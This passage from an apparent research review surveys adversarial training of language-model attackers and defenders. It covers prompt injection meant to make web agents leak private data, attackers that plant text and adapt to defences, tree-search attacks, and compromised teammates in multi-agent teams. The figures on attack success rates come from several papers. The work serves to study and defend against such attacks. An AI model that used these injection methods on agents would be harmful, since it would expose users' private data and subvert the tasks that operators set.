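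AdvGame's finished defender reached state-of-the-art results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while staying useful. But AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its weights, rewards, judge and averaging, so a better score would not show which change was responsible.

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further and train agents to collaborate for safety. Such agents are still moving targets for each other, like the two guards.

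### Keeping the old attackers

One way to keep a defender from forgetting how to resist old attackers is to keep them in its training. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompt injection. The agent carries out tasks on web pages while holding invented private data, such as a password, and the attacker adds text to each page to make the agent leak it. In each round, the agent trains against attackers drawn evenly from all earlier rounds, while the newest attacker trains only against the newest agent. If the agent fails its task without leaking anything, both sides lose a point, so the attacker can't win just by disrupting the task.

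The paper includes a cross-play table for agents based on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each entry is the percentage of attempts in which the attacker obtained private data. "Imitation" is a warm-up in which both sides copy successful games by a larger model.

| Attacker | Agent after imitation | Agent after 5 rounds | Agent after 10 rounds | Agent after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 22 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
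| After 5 rounds | 30 | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| After 10 rounds | 45 | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| After 15 rounds | 53 | 45 | 42 | 37 |

The agent got better against any one attacker, but the attackers improved faster, so the current attacker's success rate against the current agent rose from 22% to 37%. Someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that the agent was getting worse. The results show no cycling, although 15 rounds is a short run.

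Wang and colleagues also trained an agent without a population, against only the latest attacker. The strongest attacker from any of the runs succeeded 55% of the time against the original model, 41% against this agent, and 34% against the agent trained with a population. That attacker came from the population run, so the population agent had already trained against earlier versions of it. But the attacker from the other run also succeeded less often against the population agent (6%) than against the other agent (10%), which makes it less likely that the population agent did better only because it had trained against similar attackers.

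The benefit did not carry over to a second model, Qwen3 14B. The final attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the untrained Qwen agent and 17% of the time against the fully trained one. The untrained model was already hard to attack, which left less room for improvement. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark for prompt injection, training lowered attack success only from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen.

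*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea at OpenAI on a far larger scale, using about as much computation as the company spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks even though both sides were learning. This qualifies Self-RedTeam's result that learning on both sides was enough to keep attacks varied. *GPT-Red* trained the attacker against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, which forced it to look for the weaknesses of the particular model it faced. After an early version had trained against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one defender often failed against others.

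In a smaller experiment with one attacker and one defender, attack success repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist a class of attacks, then recovered when the attacker found another. In cross-play, later attackers did better against almost every saved defender, so the attacker kept its old skills as it found new ones. Attackers trained on their own did well mainly against the defender they had trained with.

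OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then its latest model. In a prompt-injection exercise outside the training tasks, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks during the exercise, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would do. In harder tests, with attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues had held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

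### Two systems from 2026

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) stores old policies for both the agent and the attacker, and trains each side against a mixture of current and stored opponents. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, works through tasks that take several tool calls. The attacker can plant text at more than one point and adapt to how the agent responded to its last attempt. Programs, rather than a fallible judge, check whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the task. In a final stage, two stronger language models do the tasks while the stored attackers interfere, and the agent learns to copy the runs that were both safe and successful.

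The table covers 1,187 cases in which a trained attacker adapts to the agent.

| Training | Attack success | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Agent only, against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Both sides, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Both sides, latest and stored opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then copying stronger models | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Stored opponents lowered attack success by about two points, a small gain given that there appears to have been only one training run of each kind. Most of the fall in attack success came from the last stage, but co-training supplied both the attackers for that stage and the agent that entered it. Zhang and colleagues tested these two contributions separately. Copying stronger models under fixed attacks, with no co-training, left attack success at 15.0%. Starting from the co-trained agent reduced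 it to 9.0%, using the co-trained attackers reduced it to 6.0%, and doing both reduced it to about 0.2%.

They also ran an adversarial policy search against the finished agent, starting from a co-trained attacker. Its success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is encouraging, but successes were so rare that the search may have suffered from disengagement.

The results are less impressive against a different attacker. On the AgentLAB benchmark, where GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, attack success was 37.4% for the original model, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the final stage. The final stage almost eliminated the trained attacker's successes but reduced GPT-5.4's success rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker shares the defender's base model, and that other kinds of attackers could expose weaknesses it misses.

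*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses alternating training, but its attacker has no policy of its own to train. In each round, a tree search tests attacks written by another language model, GLM-5.2, and focuses on branches that have succeeded, especially those where the defender took longer to go wrong. The defender then trains on the successful attacks, mixed with ordinary tasks.

The search keeps its success counts from round to round while the defender changes, so it too relies on stale experience. A branch that worked in nine of its first ten attempts still has a recorded success rate of 30% after 20 failures in a row. A bonus for rarely tried branches helps the search switch to other branches.

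Yang and colleagues froze each side in turn on AgentDojo. With both sides changing, attack success fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. With the defender frozen, it rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. With the attacks frozen, it dropped to 4.5% within three rounds and ended at 0%. As in Self-RedTeam, the defender that looked most secure in training was weaker afterwards. In the final test, the defender trained on frozen attacks let through 9.7% of attacks, compared with 4.2% for the one that had faced a changing attacker.

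Two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence under test succeeded against the finished CODEL defender 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. These rates are two to three times as high as in the main test, but lower than the same attacks achieved against the other defences compared.

### Teams of language models

All the work discussed so far involves a single defender. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the team problem. It trains three agents, each a separate model, to solve tasks together while attackers learn to corrupt them. An earlier system, *Evo-MARL* (2025), also trained all the agents jointly, but its attack prompts evolved by mutation and selection instead of coming from a learning attacker.

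The agents pass messages along a chain, up a tree to one agent that writes the final answer, or between every pair. A defender's reward combines safety, success at the task and correct formatting. Safety counts twice as much as the task in the first half of training, and the two weights swap in the second half. The reward depends on the agent's own replies as well as the team's final output. Otherwise, an agent that behaved unsafely would get the full reward whenever its teammates kept the final output safe.

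Pan and colleagues compared their teams with untrained teams and with teams watched by a separate guard agent. These results are for the larger, 7-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics problems, when an attacker has tampered with the user's instructions. The first three numeric columns show how often the team's final output was harmful.

| Communication | Untrained | With a guard agent | Co-trained | Co-trained agents unsafe at some point |
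|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 25.6% | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Tree | 35.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Every pair | 28.3% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 36.1% |

The test has only about 60 problems, so the difference between 8.3% and 6.7% is one problem. The last column matters more for a team. When every agent could talk to every other, over a third of the agents behaved unsafely at some point, even though the final output was rarely harmful. If the agents could act on their own, by sending emails or deleting files, they could do harm even when the final output was harmless.

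Another test gives one of the three agents a malicious character, much like the compromised teammate in SMAC. Harmful outputs fell from 21.8% to 1.0% when the agents communicated in a chain, from 16.8% to 6.9% in a tree, and from 33.7% to 0% with full communication. In this test, training against learning attackers reduced attack success by 12% compared with training against a fixed pool of attacks. The advantage was marginal in the two tests that corrupted messages or instructions. Training the agents together also worked better than training them one at a time, by 12% in the test with a malicious teammate.

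The moving-target problem shows up most clearly in how the team learns. Pan and colleagues compare each agent's reward with the average for its side in the same game. If three defenders earn 2, 2 and −1, the average is 1, so the method reinforces what the first two did and discourages what the third did. When they removed this shared average, training became unsteady and performance got worse in the later stages. The defenders' replies also shrank by about 13% over the last 50 steps, possibly because saying less had become the safest policy. The experiment doesn't show how much of the instability came from the attackers and how much came from teammates affecting one another.

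The remedy also works only when the defenders' rewards differ within a game. If all three earn the same reward, they learn nothing from that game, whether they all succeeded or all failed. A team whose members share a single reward would therefore never learn under this formula, and would need a baseline that compares one game with another.

All three tests use existing attack methods. The results show that co-trained teams resist known attacks, but not how well they would resist a new attacker trained to beat them.
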